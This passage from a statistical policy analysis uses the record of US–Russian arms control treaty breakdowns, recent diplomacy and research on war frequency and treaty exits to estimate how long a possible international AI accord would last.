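Both governments have said several times since then that they want to talk, but no formal talks have begun. In June the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said that Moscow had noticed American signals about discussing strategic stability, but that a proper dialogue would require the United States to change its policy towards Russia (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper). On 25 September the White House said that Trump, after hosting Xi Jinping in Washington, had called for negotiations among the United States, Russia and China (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026)). Three days later Peskov said that talks between Washington and Moscow should have begun "yesterday". On 1 October Putin said that Russia was willing to negotiate but had received no answer to its proposals,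 according to Vedomosti. But on 20 October Ryabkov said he saw no basis for a dialogue on arms control, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported.

Trump, Putin and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump had made three-way nuclear talks a priority for the trip. The declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has four points, and only the last concerns nuclear weapons. It repeats that nobody can win a nuclear war and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It sets no date, agenda or limit, and it does not mention New START or Putin's offer.

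Trump played down the chance of limits almost at once. He told Reuters on the flight home that an agreement would be "a very hard thing for me as a president to do" (The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*). He had told Fox News that morning that China would stop its build-up only if the United States cut 2,000 weapons. The next day he said it was hard to accept a deal that halved every arsenal when the United States was ahead (The National's *Trump invokes Yalta as he outlines vision for US, Russia and China*, 2026). But he left open the possibility that the three countries might inspect one another's arsenals, according to Vedomosti, and he said he and Xi had agreed on some safeguards for AI.

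The best evidence of progress is that China agreed to talk at all. Beijing had long refused three-way discussions because its arsenal was so much smaller. It held nuclear talks with Washington in November 2023 but did not continue them, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The Arms Control Association points out that Xi's statement before the Shenzhen meeting left out the usual condition that the two larger powers make deep cuts first. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations called the declaration "far from meaningful arms control" but a reasonable start towards stability (WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*).

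On 20 November Ryabkov told the news agency Interfax that there were no grounds to expect formal nuclear talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well. He thought China's position had not changed. He repeated that Russia would not discuss nuclear risks apart from everything else that affects strategic stability, including new military technologies.

The United States wants the next agreement to include China and cover Russia's short-range weapons. Russia wants it to include Britain and France, and wants a better relationship with Washington beforehand. China has asked the United States and Russia to cut their arsenals first. A limit on arsenals in 2027 would require at least one of the three governments to drop a long-held condition.

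### Breakdown, lapse or full term

The table of ten agreements codes New START as a breakdown on 21 February 2023. The treaty could also be coded as lapsing on 5 February 2026, or as serving its full term, since it lasted fifteen years, the longest its text allowed.

The two governments also disagree about who is to blame. On 1 October 2026 Putin said that the United States, not Russia, had left the agreements restraining the arms race (RIA Novosti). He is right about the ABM and INF treaties, and Russia never legally left New START, but it did formally withdraw from Open Skies and the CFE Treaty. The United States considers Russia's suspension "legally invalid", which implies that New START ran until 2026, but it blames Russia for the treaty's failure.

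The next table shows how each coding changes the recent record if the dates of the other nine agreements stay the same. The last column counts lapses and breakdowns together.

| Coding of New START | Breakdowns since 2000 | Treaty-years since 2000 | Yearly breakdown rate | Yearly rate with lapses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown in 2023 | 5 | 130 | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| Lapse in 2026 | 4 | 133 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
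| Full term served | 4 | 133 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Coding New START as a lapse or as having run its full term, instead of as a breakdown, raises the chance that an agreement lasts ten years without breaking down from 68% to 74%. These two codings give different results only if the forecaster also counts expiry as a failure. In that case, the first two rows also count START I, which lapsed in 2009, as a failure. The last row leaves it out because START I also ran its full agreed term, and a forecaster who excuses New START for that reason has to excuse START I too.

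Including lapses in a yearly rate is misleading, because a treaty can lapse only on a date written in it. In 2023 there was no chance that New START would lapse within a year, and by January 2026 it was almost certain to lapse within weeks. Estimating the chance of renewal separately avoids this problem, but the evidence for it is very thin. Agreements on the list have reached an agreed end date four times: SALT I in 1977, START I in 2009, and New START in 2021 and 2026. The parties extended the agreement only once, in 2021.

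Dating New START's end to March 2020, when inspections stopped, would make the recent rate 3.9% instead of 3.8%. The rate depends much more on whether the case counts as a breakdown at all.

The coding of New START also matters more if a forecaster discards the older decades to avoid outdated evidence. In the ten years to 5 February 2026, the list has three breakdowns in about 35 treaty-years if New START counts as a breakdown, a rate of 8.6% a year. If it counts as a lapse, there are two in about 38, or 5.3%. Without the two nuclear test treaties, the rates are 20% and 11%.

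Both sides apparently stayed at or near New START's limits for three years after the 2023 suspension, which is a reason not to count the suspension as a breakdown. If the question about an AI accord is only whether either country will go far above an agreed cap, New START counts as fifteen years without a failure, but if the question is whether each country can still check the other's compliance, the treaty failed well before it expired.

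## Testing whether the breakdown rate rose after 2000

The ten-treaty table has no breakdowns in 74.2 treaty-years before 2000 and five in 130.2 treaty-years since. The yearly breakdown rate is therefore zero before 2000, 3.8% since, and 2.4% for the whole record. With so few breakdowns, chance alone could produce a gap this large.

### How uncertain each rate is

If the breakdown rate before 2000 was r a year, the chance of 74.2 treaty-years without a breakdown is exp(−74.2r). That chance falls to one in twenty when r is 4.0%, so rates up to about 4% are hard to rule out. It is one half when r is 0.93%, so 1% a year is a sensible estimate if a single figure is needed.

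The breakdown rate after 2000 plausibly lies between 1.5% and 8.1% a year. At 1.5%, the chance of five or more breakdowns in 130 treaty-years would be one in twenty, as would the chance of five or fewer at 8.1%. The earlier rate plausibly lies between zero and 4.0%. The two ranges overlap, so a single rate of, say, 2.5% a year could have produced the record both before and after 2000.

### The exact test

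Suppose that the rate never changed. The chance of exactly k breakdowns in T treaty-years is then exp(−rT)(rT)^k / k!, which statisticians call the Poisson distribution. The chance of what actually happened is the product of two such terms, one for no breakdowns in 74.2 treaty-years and one for five in 130.2:

exp(−74.2r) × exp(−130.2r)(130.2r)^5 / 5!

Nobody knows r, but the test can do without it. Take the five breakdowns as given and ask only how they divide between the two periods. That means dividing the expression above by the chance of five breakdowns in all 204.4 treaty-years, exp(−204.4r)(204.4r)^5 / 5!. The exponentials, the factorials and r all cancel, which leaves

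(130.2 / 204.4)^5 = 0.105.

The recent period has 64% of the treaty-years. If the breakdown rate were constant, each breakdown would have a 64% chance of falling in that period, and the chance that all five fall in it would be about 10%. Without the two nuclear test treaties, the period's share drops to 58% and the chance that all five fall in it drops to about 7%.

This 10% is the chance of such an uneven split if the rate was constant. It is not the chance that the rate was constant, which also depends on how likely a change seemed beforehand. Researchers by convention call a result significant when this figure is below 5%, so this one is not significant. No result with five breakdowns could have been, because all five came after 2000 and that is already the most uneven split possible. It would take seven, all after 2000, to get below 5%. If the true rate had risen from 1% to 4% a year,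 the test would have detected the rise only about one time in eight. The result is therefore weak evidence that the rate rose, and its lack of significance is almost no evidence that the rate didn't rise.

The best-fitting pair of rates, zero for the earlier period and 3.8% a year for the later one, makes the record 9.5 times as likely as the best-fitting constant rate does. That overstates the evidence for a change, because the two rates were chosen to fit the data. If each rate could instead have been anything, with low values more likely than high ones and an average of 2.5% a year, the record is about three times as likely with separate rates for the two periods as with a single rate. A forecaster who started at even odds would then think it about 75% likely that the rate changed, before allowing for the problems below.

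### Picking the year 2000

People use 2000 as the cut-off because they already know the breakdowns came after it. This mistake is called the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, after a man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. The remedy is to try other cut-off years, especially ones that may matter for reasons other than the breakdowns.

| Cut-off | Treaty-years before / after | Breakdowns before / after | Chance of at least as many after, at a constant rate |
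|---|---|---|---|
| End of the Soviet Union, December 1991 | 30 / 175 | 0 / 5 | 45% |
| Start of 2000 | 74 / 130 | 0 / 5 | 10% |
| George W. Bush's inauguration, January 2001 | 80 / 124 | 0 / 5 | 8% |
| Just before the ABM Treaty ended, June 2002 | 89 / 115 | 0 / 5 | 6% |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea, March 2014 | 160 / 44 | 2 / 3 | 7% |

A historian would probably have chosen the end of the Soviet Union as the cut-off in advance, and that date gives no evidence of a change. The most striking figure in the table is for June 2002, the only cut-off whose choice depends entirely on knowing when the first breakdown occurred.

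We can test for a rise without choosing a cut-off year by laying the 204 treaty-years end to end in calendar order, so that a year with six treaties in force takes up six times as much of the line as a year with one. If the breakdown rate is constant, each breakdown is equally likely to fall anywhere along the line. The five breakdowns fall 44%, 62%, 90%, 94% and 97% of the way along, an average of 77%. Five random points would average 77% or more only about 1.5% of the time. This is much stronger evidence of a rise than the before-and-after split, because it takes into account that three of the five breakdowns came close together at the end.

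Both calculations need a correction. They treat the number of treaty-years as fixed, but a treaty that breaks down stops adding years to the line. After Russia suspended New START, only the two test treaties were still adding to it, so the fifth breakdown was almost bound to fall near the end. Ending the line at the fifth breakdown and considering only where the other four fall raises the before-and-after figure from 10% to 15%, and the figure without a cut-off from 1.5% to 4%.

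### Five breakdowns or three

The tests also assume that the breakdowns were independent, but they were not. The same American administration left the INF Treaty and Open Skies within two years. Russian officials had warned that the American exit from the ABM Treaty would endanger other agreements. Linked events cluster even when the average rate is constant, so a cluster is less surprising than the formulas imply.

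A rough way to allow for this is to count linked breakdowns as one event and leave the number of treaty-years unchanged. If the INF Treaty and Open Skies count as one decision, there are four events. The chance that all of them fall after 2000 rises to 16%, and the figure for the test without a cut-off rises from 1.5% to 5%. If New START is also counted as part of a single collapse between 2019 and 2023, there are three events and the figures become 26% and 19%.

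Three is probably too few, because Russia suspended New START under a different American president and during a war unrelated to Trump's reasons for leaving Open Skies. Four seems about right. Either way, most of the apparent strength of the test without a cut-off comes from counting the last three breakdowns as separate pieces of evidence.

### Other ways of counting

The choice of agreements and definitions changes the results about as much as the choice of test. The next table repeats the before-and-after test for seven defensible ways of counting. The ranges in brackets are worked out as above. The last column gives the chance that, if the breakdown rate were constant, at least this many of the breakdowns would fall after 2000.

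| What is counted | Yearly rate before 2000 | Yearly rate since 2000 | Chance at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten agreements | 0% (0–4.0%) | 3.8% (1.5–8.1%) | 10% |
| Without the two test treaties | 0% (0–5.3%) | 6.4% (2.5–13.5%) | 7% |
| New START as a lapse | 0% (0–4.0%) | 3.0% (1.0–6.9%) | 17% |
| Breakdown only if the whole treaty ends | 0% (0–4.0%) | 2.0% (0.5–5.0%) | 31% |
| Informal restraint included, with the American exit from the SALT limits in 1986 | 0.9% (0–4.2%) | 3.8% (1.5–8.1%) | 15% |
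| Agreements on bomb material included | 0% (0–3.7%) | 4.0% (1.8–7.9%) | 7% |
| Six global treaties included | 0% (0–1.3%) | 1.7% (0.7–3.7%) | 5% |

The recent rate is higher in every row, and the chance of such a difference if the rate were constant ranges from 5% to 31%. The evidence for a rise is strongest in the row with the lowest recent rate. Adding the global treaties more than doubles the treaty-years without adding a breakdown, and it adds proportionally more treaty-years to the older period. Someone could therefore argue from the same list that treaties rarely break down today and that they break down more often than they used to.

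For the narrower class of agreements that limit the two countries' own forces, the breakdown rate was probably between zero and 4% before 2000, most likely about 1%. Since then it has probably been between 1.5% and 8%, most likely between 3% and 6%. The top of the recent range depends on leaving out the two test treaties.

### What a breakdown rate misses

The breakdown rate understates the change in one respect, because a rate per treaty-year does not reflect the falling number of treaties in force. If governments stop making treaties, breakdowns will eventually stop too, because no treaties will be left to break. Seven of the ten agreements were in force in the second half of 2003, and two are in force now. No new one has taken effect since February 2011.

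Counting lapsed treaties as failures weakens the evidence that the breakdown rate rose. SALT I lapsed in 1977 and START I in 2009, so adding both gives one failure before 2000 and six since, and the chance of such a split at a constant rate rises to 21%. Both treaties lapsed while the governments were negotiating a successor. New START expired without such negotiations, but it is one of the five breakdowns already counted, so adding its expiry too would count the same failure twice.

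Some cooperation has stopped without any treaty on the list breaking down, and this also points towards a change. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States formally proposed a dialogue on nuclear arms control to Russia in September 2023 and Russia declined that December. The two countries had held no broad talks on strategic stability since January 2022. Talks also stopped during the Cold War, when Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in Geneva in November 1983, but they were back in new talks by March 1985. The current gap in talks is already more than three times as long.

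The table also leaves out two failures from the older period, SALT II and START II, which never took effect. A forecaster who adds only the recent failures will overestimate how much the breakdown rate rose.

### The same dispute about war

Researchers who study war have argued over nearly the same problem for more than a decade. The great powers have not fought a war on the scale of the two world wars since 1945, a period the historian John Lewis Gaddis named the "long peace". The psychologist Steven Pinker included the long peace in his broader argument that violence has declined. Sceptics replied that a period without such wars can occur by chance.

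*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) restates an analysis that Clauset first published in 2018. He used the Correlates of War dataset, which has 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He compared these wars with a model by the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, in which new wars begin at a constant yearly rate. Their sizes follow a power law that also stays the same over time, with most wars small and a few enormous. Clauset found that the whole record fits this model.

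He then looked at large wars, the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether chance could explain the drop, he ran repeated simulations that kept the dates on which the 95 wars began but drew each war's size at random from the recorded sizes. About 62% of the simulations contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the long peace.

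The 62% is so high largely because Clauset allowed the quiet stretch to fall anywhere in the record. If someone had named the years 1940 to 2003 in advance, and the 24 large wars were equally likely to fall at any time in the 181 years, five or fewer would have fallen in that period about 10% of the time. By coincidence, this is almost the same as the result for treaties. The same quiet period can therefore look fairly unusual if it was chosen in advance, but entirely ordinary if the test allows for searching the record for it. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of forecasting methods, warns that the long peace may be a case of the sharpshooter fallacy. It also quotes an earlier writer who called nearly forty years of peace "unparalleled" just after that peace had ended.

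Clauset's data could rule out a dramatic change but not a moderate one, and he did not conclude that nothing had changed. He estimated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before the difference became statistically significant, or only a few decades less if there were no large wars at all.

After Clauset lectured in Oslo in January 2018, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort replied to him in a post on the University of Oslo website. Hjort objected that Clauset's power law described only the 51 largest wars. He also searched those 51 for the date at which their sizes changed most, and found it was 7 February 1965, during the Vietnam War. Wars after that date were smaller, with a p-value of 0.007 (the chance of a difference at least that big if nothing had changed).

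That p-value is too low, because Hjort tested a date he had chosen as the best dividing point in the same data. His test for a change at an unspecified date did not reject a constant pattern, and a version designed to detect a single change gave a p-value of 0.06. He acknowledged that the range of possible dates was very wide.

Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, developed this into a fuller method by modelling the sizes of all 95 wars rather than only the largest, allowing for the power law and measuring the uncertainty about the date. The most likely change-point moved to 1950, the start of the Korean War. Nygård told Apollon, the university's research magazine, that wars after Korea had killed a quarter as many people as those before. Hjort told the magazine that the break might also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. In slides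 from a later workshop, Hjort (2022, *The CAS Year*) reported that the change was significant for the upper quartile of war sizes, with a p-value of 0.022, but not for the median.

Other researchers have proposed the 1830s, 1910 and 1994, which *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists alongside 1950 and 1965. Several methods give 1950, which is some evidence for that date, although they were mostly applied to the same wars.

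*After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, is the reply closest to the treaty problem because it tests how often wars begin rather than how large they are. They argue that the Correlates of War list makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful. For most of that century, the list includes a war only if Britain or France recognised the belligerents as states, which leaves out many colonial wars. They used Project Mars, a newer list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011.

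On that list, about 1.34 wars began each year up to 1950. At that rate, about 82 would have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. Spagat and his colleagues put the chance of so few at that rate at less than one in 10,000. For wars above the median size the chance was about 3%, and for the largest quarter they found no good evidence of a decline. They point out that their method would usually miss a 30% slowdown among wars of above-median size, so the lack of evidence for the largest wars is only weak evidence that their rate held steady.

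Their calculation treats the rate before 1950 as known exactly, but that rate is an estimate. The test used above for treaties does not make that assumption. Applied to their counts, it gives a probability of less than one in 1,000 for all wars and about 6% for wars of above-median size. The evidence for a decline in the number of conventional wars remains strong, but the evidence on bigger wars becomes borderline.

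The two sides therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The record of very large wars is too short to show a change, as Clauset argues, and smaller conventional wars have become rarer, as Spagat and his colleagues argue. Much of the remaining dispute is about what to count and whether to divide battle deaths by world population. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that almost any series divided by it would appear to fall. Spagat and his colleagues think the adjustment is reasonable, and it strengthens their result.

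Using treaty-years as the denominator assumes that each extra treaty adds another chance of a breakdown. If breakdowns depend mainly on relations between the two governments, calendar years might be the better unit. The 27 calendar years before 2000 had no breakdowns, and the 26 since have had five. At a constant rate, all five would fall in the later period only about 3% of the time. Counting linked breakdowns together leaves three and raises that probability to 12%.

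Researchers on war got a clearer answer by using a longer list of wars, but the list of US–Russian treaties can't be extended in the same way. Only the two nuclear-testing treaties are still in force, and even if both broke down tomorrow, the exact test would give a p-value of 4%.

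## Checking whether governments leave treaties more often in general

The US–Russian breakdown rate probably rose after 2000, but that record comes from only two governments. If governments everywhere now leave agreements more readily, an AI accord would face the higher rate whoever signed it, but the rise matters less for an accord that includes China, for example, if only Washington and Moscow have changed.

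Three datasets are large enough to test for a general rise in exits. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) summarise their record of exits from international organisations in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*. Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) counts denunciations, or formal withdrawals from treaties. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* includes only unilateral exits, in which one state leaves while the other members stay bound. None covers treaties between two states.

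| Dataset | Years | Exits counted | Set against | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | 1914–2022, later extended to 2026 | 488 exits from international organisations: 387 withdrawals and 101 suspensions by the other members | 534 organisations, 198 countries | No rise in withdrawals |
| Helfer | 1945–2004 | 1,547 denunciations of multilateral treaties | 32,021 ratifications | Number rises; rate is level or falls slightly |
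| Schmidt | 1945–2010 | 572 unilateral exits from multilateral treaties | 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 treaties | No clear change in the rate |

### Exits from organisations and treaties

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count withdrawals only from formal organisations, meaning those with a founding treaty, at least three member states and a secretariat. They searched news archives for departures and added cases from the organisations' own records. The 387 withdrawals come to about 3.5 a year worldwide. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, they extended the series to 2026 and found no escalation over the past 10 to 15 years. The number of organisations and members has grown, so withdrawals look rarer still as a share of memberships.

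At 3.5 withdrawals a year, fifteen years should bring about 53, and chance alone could move that figure by 15 either way. These data might therefore not show a rise of a quarter, but they would probably show a doubling. News archives are fuller for recent decades, so the search probably missed more of the older withdrawals. That alone would make withdrawals appear to rise, which makes the flat trend more convincing.

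Frequent threats to leave may make people think withdrawals are rising, but governments seldom follow through. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that governments don't carry out about 90% of their threats. In 2018, for example, President Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs for the United States and stayed in. The two researchers also found no systematic link between withdrawals and populist or nationalist governments. States leave more often when their preferences have diverged from those of other members, or when they are losing power.

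Withdrawals cluster in some periods. Between 1935 and 1940, the Axis powers and several other European and Latin American states left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization. The Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization (WHO) and other global bodies between 1949 and 1952. In 1979, the Iranian revolution led to withdrawals from the Central Treaty Organization, a Western-backed alliance in the Middle East. The period clearly affected the withdrawal rate in these cases, but the rate fell back within a few years each time.

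Helfer found that treaty denunciations grew over the decades, averaging one every ten days after 1975. But this count can mislead, because the number of states and treaties grew too. When Helfer divided the exits in each five-year period by all the ratifications the United Nations had registered up to then, the rate stayed level or fell slightly. This method is slightly biased towards a falling rate, because the total still includes ratifications of treaties that have expired.

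Many of these departures did not involve a dispute. Schmidt found 1,430 withdrawals in the UN's records and classed only 572 as unilateral. In most of the others, the members ended a treaty together or left it for a newer one, as they did in moving from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade to the World Trade Organization. Any state that ratifies the 1973 labour convention on the minimum working age automatically leaves nine older agreements. Helfer's total includes departures of this kind, which count as replacements under the definitions used for the US–Russian list.

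Schmidt reports no clear change in the rate, but only in an appendix and without a formal test, and his data include only 25 exits from before 1962. They also stop in 2010, before the INF Treaty, Open Skies and New START broke down. The only evidence for later years comes from von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, who leave out treaties without a permanent headquarters and give New START as an example. So none of the three datasets covers arms control treaties in the years when most of the US–Russian breakdowns happened.

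### Departures since 2024

The case for a recent rise in exits rests on a cluster from the past two years or so. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered his departments to stop taking part in and funding 66 international bodies, 31 of them in the UN system, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The decision followed a review he had ordered on 4 February 2025, according to the memorandum in the Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The list includes the UN climate convention and the International Law Commission but not NATO, according to The Record's *US announces withdrawal from dozens of international treaties*.

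The figure of 66 greatly overstates the number of withdrawals as researchers define them. Good Authority reports that only six of the bodies are formal organisations, including the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Most of the others outside the UN are forums, coalitions, funds and programmes. A few UN bodies, such as the UN University, have no member states, so no government can leave them. The order means that the United States will stop participating in or funding the UN bodies as far as the law permits.

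Six would still be a record for the United States, which had left only 18 organisations in its history and never more than two in a year. It also announced in 2025 that it would leave the WHO and UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation. If all eight exits take effect in 2026, the United States alone will account for more than twice the usual worldwide number of 3.5 a year. If that rate were constant, a year with eight or more withdrawals should still occur about once in 35 years, or three times between 1914 and 2022. Even eight would therefore be weak evidence that the long-run rate had changed, particularly as one government made all the decisions. The United States may also reverse them, as it has left UNESCO twice before and returned both times.

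The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which outlaws antipersonnel mines, is closer to the arms control record. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced they were leaving it, and in July Ukraine declared it was suspending its obligations. Responsible Statecraft's *What use is a mine ban treaty*, an opinion article that opposes these decisions, reports that the treaty's members, meeting in Geneva that December, stated that it does not allow suspension, which left Ukraine legally bound. Ukraine's announcement would still count as a breakdown under the rule used for the US–Russian list, which goes by what a government announces, whether or not the law permits it.

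Lithuania decided in mid-2024 to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The article argues that the muted response of Lithuania's allies encouraged the later exits. That is possible, but all five countries border Russia and blamed the same threat, so they could have left without that example. Russia has never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so its neighbours left because of a danger from outside it, as the United States did when it left the ABM Treaty, citing other countries' missile programmes.

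African governments have also left regional and global bodies. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the Economic Community of West African States in January 2025, after African regional organisations had suspended them over military coups and the three had formed their own Alliance of Sahel States. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas interpret the departures as an effort to save face. Schmidt notes that Burundi had earlier left the International Criminal Court, and that South Africa and The Gambia nearly did.

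These exits have little in common beyond their timing. The American government objected to the cost and politics of the bodies it left, the five European countries feared an invasion, and the Sahel governments were reacting to sanctions imposed after their coups. Tension between the great powers may have contributed to the first two groups of exits, and similar tension accompanied the peaks before and after the Second World War. Those peaks lasted six and four years. Two years of data are too few to show whether the present cluster will fade in the same way.

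### Fewer new agreements with inspections

The Alva Myrdal Centre's database at Uppsala University seems better suited, since it covers only arms control. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, uses its 128 agreements, which date from 1817 to 2021. The "Great Expiry" it describes is the drop from 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s to none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The post was written after a two-day research event in April 2026 and has not had the scrutiny of a journal article. The database is also broader than the US–Russian list, as *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) shows, because it includes political agreements such as the 2015 Iran deal.

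These figures measure how often governments make agreements, not how long the agreements last. If governments made 17 treaties in one decade and none in the next, but kept all 17, the count of new treaties would fall to zero even though none had broken down.

Lasting treaties could even cause some of the decline, because a government that already has a working treaty on a subject has less reason to negotiate another. START I was in force for most of the 2000s, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own inspectors, for the whole decade.

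Wan and colleagues describe the years since 2010 as a time of dismantlement, but their examples are the INF Treaty and New START. Both are already on the list of ten agreements, so a forecaster who raised the breakdown rate because of this study would count them twice. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* page also has a chart of treaty withdrawals, but it is cumulative, so its line can never fall, even if governments are leaving fewer treaties each year.

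The decline in treaty-making is still a reason to lower the estimated chance that an AI accord with a fixed term will be renewed, because the parties would need to extend it or agree on a successor.

### What the wider record implies for a two-power treaty

Before the recent cluster, governments in general had not become quicker to leave treaties or organisations. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that the US–Russian breakdowns reflect a general trend. A forecaster who wants to give less weight to the decades before 2000 therefore needs a reason specific to arms control or to relations between great powers. The datasets contain too few relevant cases to rule out such a reason. Schmidt studied the first exit from each of 222 treaties, and only nine of these were security treaties, a category in which he includes agreements on narcotics and terrorism.

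Exits could also affect later agreements by making the departing state seem unreliable. Schmidt tested this by comparing the other members of the abandoned treaty with similar states outside it, before and after the exit. Over the next seven years, the members joined 7.9% fewer treaties that included the departing state, relative to the outsiders, whose behaviour did not change noticeably. The drop was largest after the Cold War, though one would expect it to be smaller if leaving treaties had become more acceptable.

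China belonged to none of the five treaties that the United States or Russia left or suspended. If Schmidt's result holds for great powers, those breakdowns should have damaged US–Russian cooperation more than they reduced China's willingness to sign an AI accord with the United States. But his estimates come from multilateral treaties, and he only suggests that his explanation could apply to treaties between two states.

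The yearly rates in these datasets can't be used as a breakdown rate for a two-power treaty because they are measured per membership, not per treaty. A treaty with 30 members adds 30 membership-years to the record every year but only one treaty-year. If the ratifications in Schmidt's data had been in force for an average of 20 years by 2010, the 572 exits would come to about 0.04% per membership-year, roughly a hundredth of the US–Russian rate of 3.8% since 2000. With a rate of 0.04%, the survival formula gives an AI accord a 99.6% chance of lasting ten years, which is implausibly high for an agreement between rivals.

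Converting the figure to a rate per treaty brings it closer. Schmidt's data have about 29 ratifications per treaty, so on the same assumption the chance that at least one member leaves a given treaty is about 1.1% a year. But a treaty with 29 members usually survives a withdrawal that would end a two-member treaty.

Helfer excluded two-party treaties partly for this reason and partly because the UN's records of them are less complete. He noted that the UN records many more denunciations of two-party treaties than of multilateral ones, but a rate can't be calculated without a count of the treaties in force. Schmidt excluded two-party treaties because the records often don't show which side ended the treaty.

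The reasons for leaving also differ. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that states often leave when they have become outliers among the members, and that about half of them later return. A treaty between two states has no majority to drift away from. It also ends when one of them leaves, so the two governments would have to negotiate again. Leaving also frees the other side from its limits, a drawback that a country quitting a timber organisation doesn't face.

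The UN's records also tend to omit governments that stop complying without giving formal notice, as Schmidt points out. Russia never gave notice of leaving New START, so a dataset built from withdrawal notices would show no exit from that treaty.

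## Separating the era from the treaty's age, its parties and its technology

Governments in general have not become quicker to leave agreements, so if the rise in US–Russian breakdowns was more than chance, the cause must be something about those treaties, the two governments or the weapons.

### Age, calendar year and signature date

A treaty's age is the current year minus the year it was signed, so any two of these numbers determine the third, which makes their effects hard to separate. Health researchers have the same problem when they ask whether obesity rises because people get older, because times have changed, or because later generations grew up differently. A treaty's signature year corresponds to a person's generation.

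Suppose the yearly breakdown rate depends on all three:

rate = constant + a × age + p × calendar year + s × signature year

A treaty's age plus its signature year always equals the calendar year. In 2017, for example, the INF Treaty, signed in 1987, was 30 years old. A rate that rises by 0.1 percentage points each calendar year therefore looks exactly like one that rises by 0.1 points with each year of age and 0.1 points with each later year of signature. More generally, adding the same number to the slopes for age (a) and signature year (s) and subtracting it from the slope for calendar year (p) leaves the rate unchanged for every treaty in every year.

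Bell (2020), in *Age period cohort analysis*, calls the set of equally good answers the "line of solutions". The data can show where the line is but not which point on it is true. Bell and Jones (2013), in *The impossibility of separating age, period and cohort effects*, argue that no model can solve this, because the problem lies in the processes being studied. A researcher has to assume something about age, period or cohort on grounds outside the data. Bell adds that the problem affects only steady trends. A sudden jump in breakdowns after 2000 could show up in the data, but only if there were enough treaties of different ages before and after it.

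The ten agreements on the list can't separate the effect of the era from the effect of a treaty's age. The oldest date from May 1972, so none could have reached 30 before May 2002. The United States left the ABM Treaty eighteen days after it turned 30, and suspended the INF Treaty 31 years after signing it. These two exits fit the idea that treaties tend to break down at about 30 just as well as the idea that the years after 2000 were dangerous.

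A forecaster who assumes that the signature date makes no difference can compare age and period directly. The next table divides the 204 treaty-years by both.

| Years since signature | Before 2000 | Since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 0 breakdowns in 36 treaty-years | 0 in 20 |
| 10 or more | 0 in 38 | 5 in 111 |

Every breakdown happened to a treaty at least ten years past its signature. If treaties of that age broke down at a constant rate, the chance that all five breakdowns would fall after 2000 would be (111/149)⁵, or 23%, compared with 10% when age is ignored. Counting age from entry into force raises the 23% to 40%. So part of the apparent era effect may be an age effect. The table slightly overstates the support for this idea, because the ten-year cutoff already reflects the fact that no treaty broke down earlier.

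An AI accord would begin in the top right cell, which holds only 20 treaty-years, nearly all from SORT and New START. At the recent breakdown rate of 3.8% a year, 20 treaty-years would pass without a breakdown nearly half the time. The record is therefore very weak evidence of how new treaties fare in the present period.

Age can't fully explain the breakdowns. Russia suspended the CFE Treaty 17 years after it was signed and New START after just under 13, while the two nuclear test treaties are both past 50 and still in force. The INF Treaty, the CFE Treaty and Open Skies were all signed between 1987 and 1992, when Soviet power was failing and Moscow had little leverage. That timing fits Russia's complaints about the CFE Treaty, but it fits the other two less well, because the United States left them first.

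### Eight explanations for five breakdowns

The ratings in the table below are judgments of how well each explanation fits each breakdown. "Yes" means that the explanation gives a main reason for the exit, and "partly" means that it contributed or made leaving easier. The last column shows whether the same condition existed before 2000 without causing a breakdown.

| Explanation | ABM 2002 | CFE 2007 | INF 2019 | Open Skies 2020 | New START 2023 | Present before 2000? |
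|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bargain had aged | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Barely |
| New weapons or technology | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| A country outside the treaty | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Alleged cheating | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Worsening relations | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Barely |
| Particular leaders | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
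| An earlier exit | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Treaty design | No | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |

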